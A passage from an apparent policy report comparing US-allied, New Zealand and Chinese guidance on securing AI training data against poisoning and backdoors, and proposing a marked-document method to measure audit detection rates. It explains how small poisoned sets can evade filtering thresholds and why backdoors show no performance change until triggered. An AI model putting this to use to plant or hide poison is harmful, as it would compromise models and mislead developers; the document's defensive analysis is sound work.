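The fullest government advice on securing training data is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with two other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend sanitising data before every training or fine-tuning run, and checking again whenever new data or user feedback enters the system. They don't single out one phase of training.

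Much of the advice concerns changes made after a developer has collected the data. The agencies recommend digitally signing datasets and every later revision, and keeping a permanent record of where data came from and who changed it. They also advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and to stop training if the check fails. These measures would make it harder for an insider to alter a small fine-tuning set unnoticed. They would also help an auditor who finds one bad document trace others from the same source.

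They do much less about a web page that was poisoned before anyone collected it. The NSA and its partners call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. One of their suggestions is to trust information only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites. This suits facts and image captions better than ordinary prose, most of which appears only once. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it.

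Two of the agencies' recommendations fit poorly with the evidence on backdoors. The first is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" the poison. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean training after the poison did weaken a backdoor, but mixing in more clean data did not prevent one. The second is to treat a sudden change in a model's performance as a sign of an attack, but a good backdoor causes no such change until someone uses the trigger.

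In March 2026, agencies from eight countries published further advice on AI supply chains, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre released as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). They consider prevention often more effective than detection for data risks, and recommend keeping outside data on isolated systems until it has passed automated tests. They also warn that a matching digital fingerprint proves only that a file is the one its publisher released, and that file may already have been poisoned. They expect each organisation to set its own priorities through a risk assessment, so developers must still decide how to divide an auditing budget.

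The NCSC-NZ version also includes a case study stating that attackers are already poisoning AI training data. It doesn't identify an incident or an affected model, so readers can't use it to estimate how often poisoned data enters a particular phase of training.

China's national standard for generative AI services comes closer to an allocation. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since November 2025, sets different levels of checking for different data:

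| Data | Required check |
|---|---|
| Each data source | Random sampling before and after collection |
| All training data | Filtering by keywords, classifiers, manual spot checks or other methods |
| Annotations that teach a model to do tasks | Manual sampling of every batch |
| Annotations that teach a model to answer safely | Approval of every item by at least one reviewer |

This concentrates human attention on small datasets used late in training while still requiring some checks on everything. But the sampling is mainly meant to find illegal or "unhealthy" content, and developers must reject a source only if more than 5% of its content is of that kind. In a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 poisoned ones make up about 0.0001%. Even if they all came from one website with 10,000 pages, they would be 2.5% of it and could pass. The standard separately requires developers to inspect the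 model regularly for backdoors and treat any they find, for example by fine-tuning.

Customers need to know which checks a developer performs and how well they work. The NSA and its partners say that model providers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods are effective. They also suggest that customers require formal certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised data, though this would not cover poison that nobody has discovered.

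Open developers already publish some relevant information. For example, the document counts before and after filtering for Olmo 3 show how selective the filters were. But to estimate d, a customer would need to know what share of poisoned documents the filters would have caught, and the counts don't show that.

A developer could estimate an audit's detection rate by secretly adding harmless marked documents to each dataset beforehand and counting how many the audit removes. If it removed 60 of 100, the estimated rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The marked documents would have to resemble several kinds of poison, and the estimate might still be too high for an attack nobody anticipated. The developer would also have to remove the remaining 40 before training.
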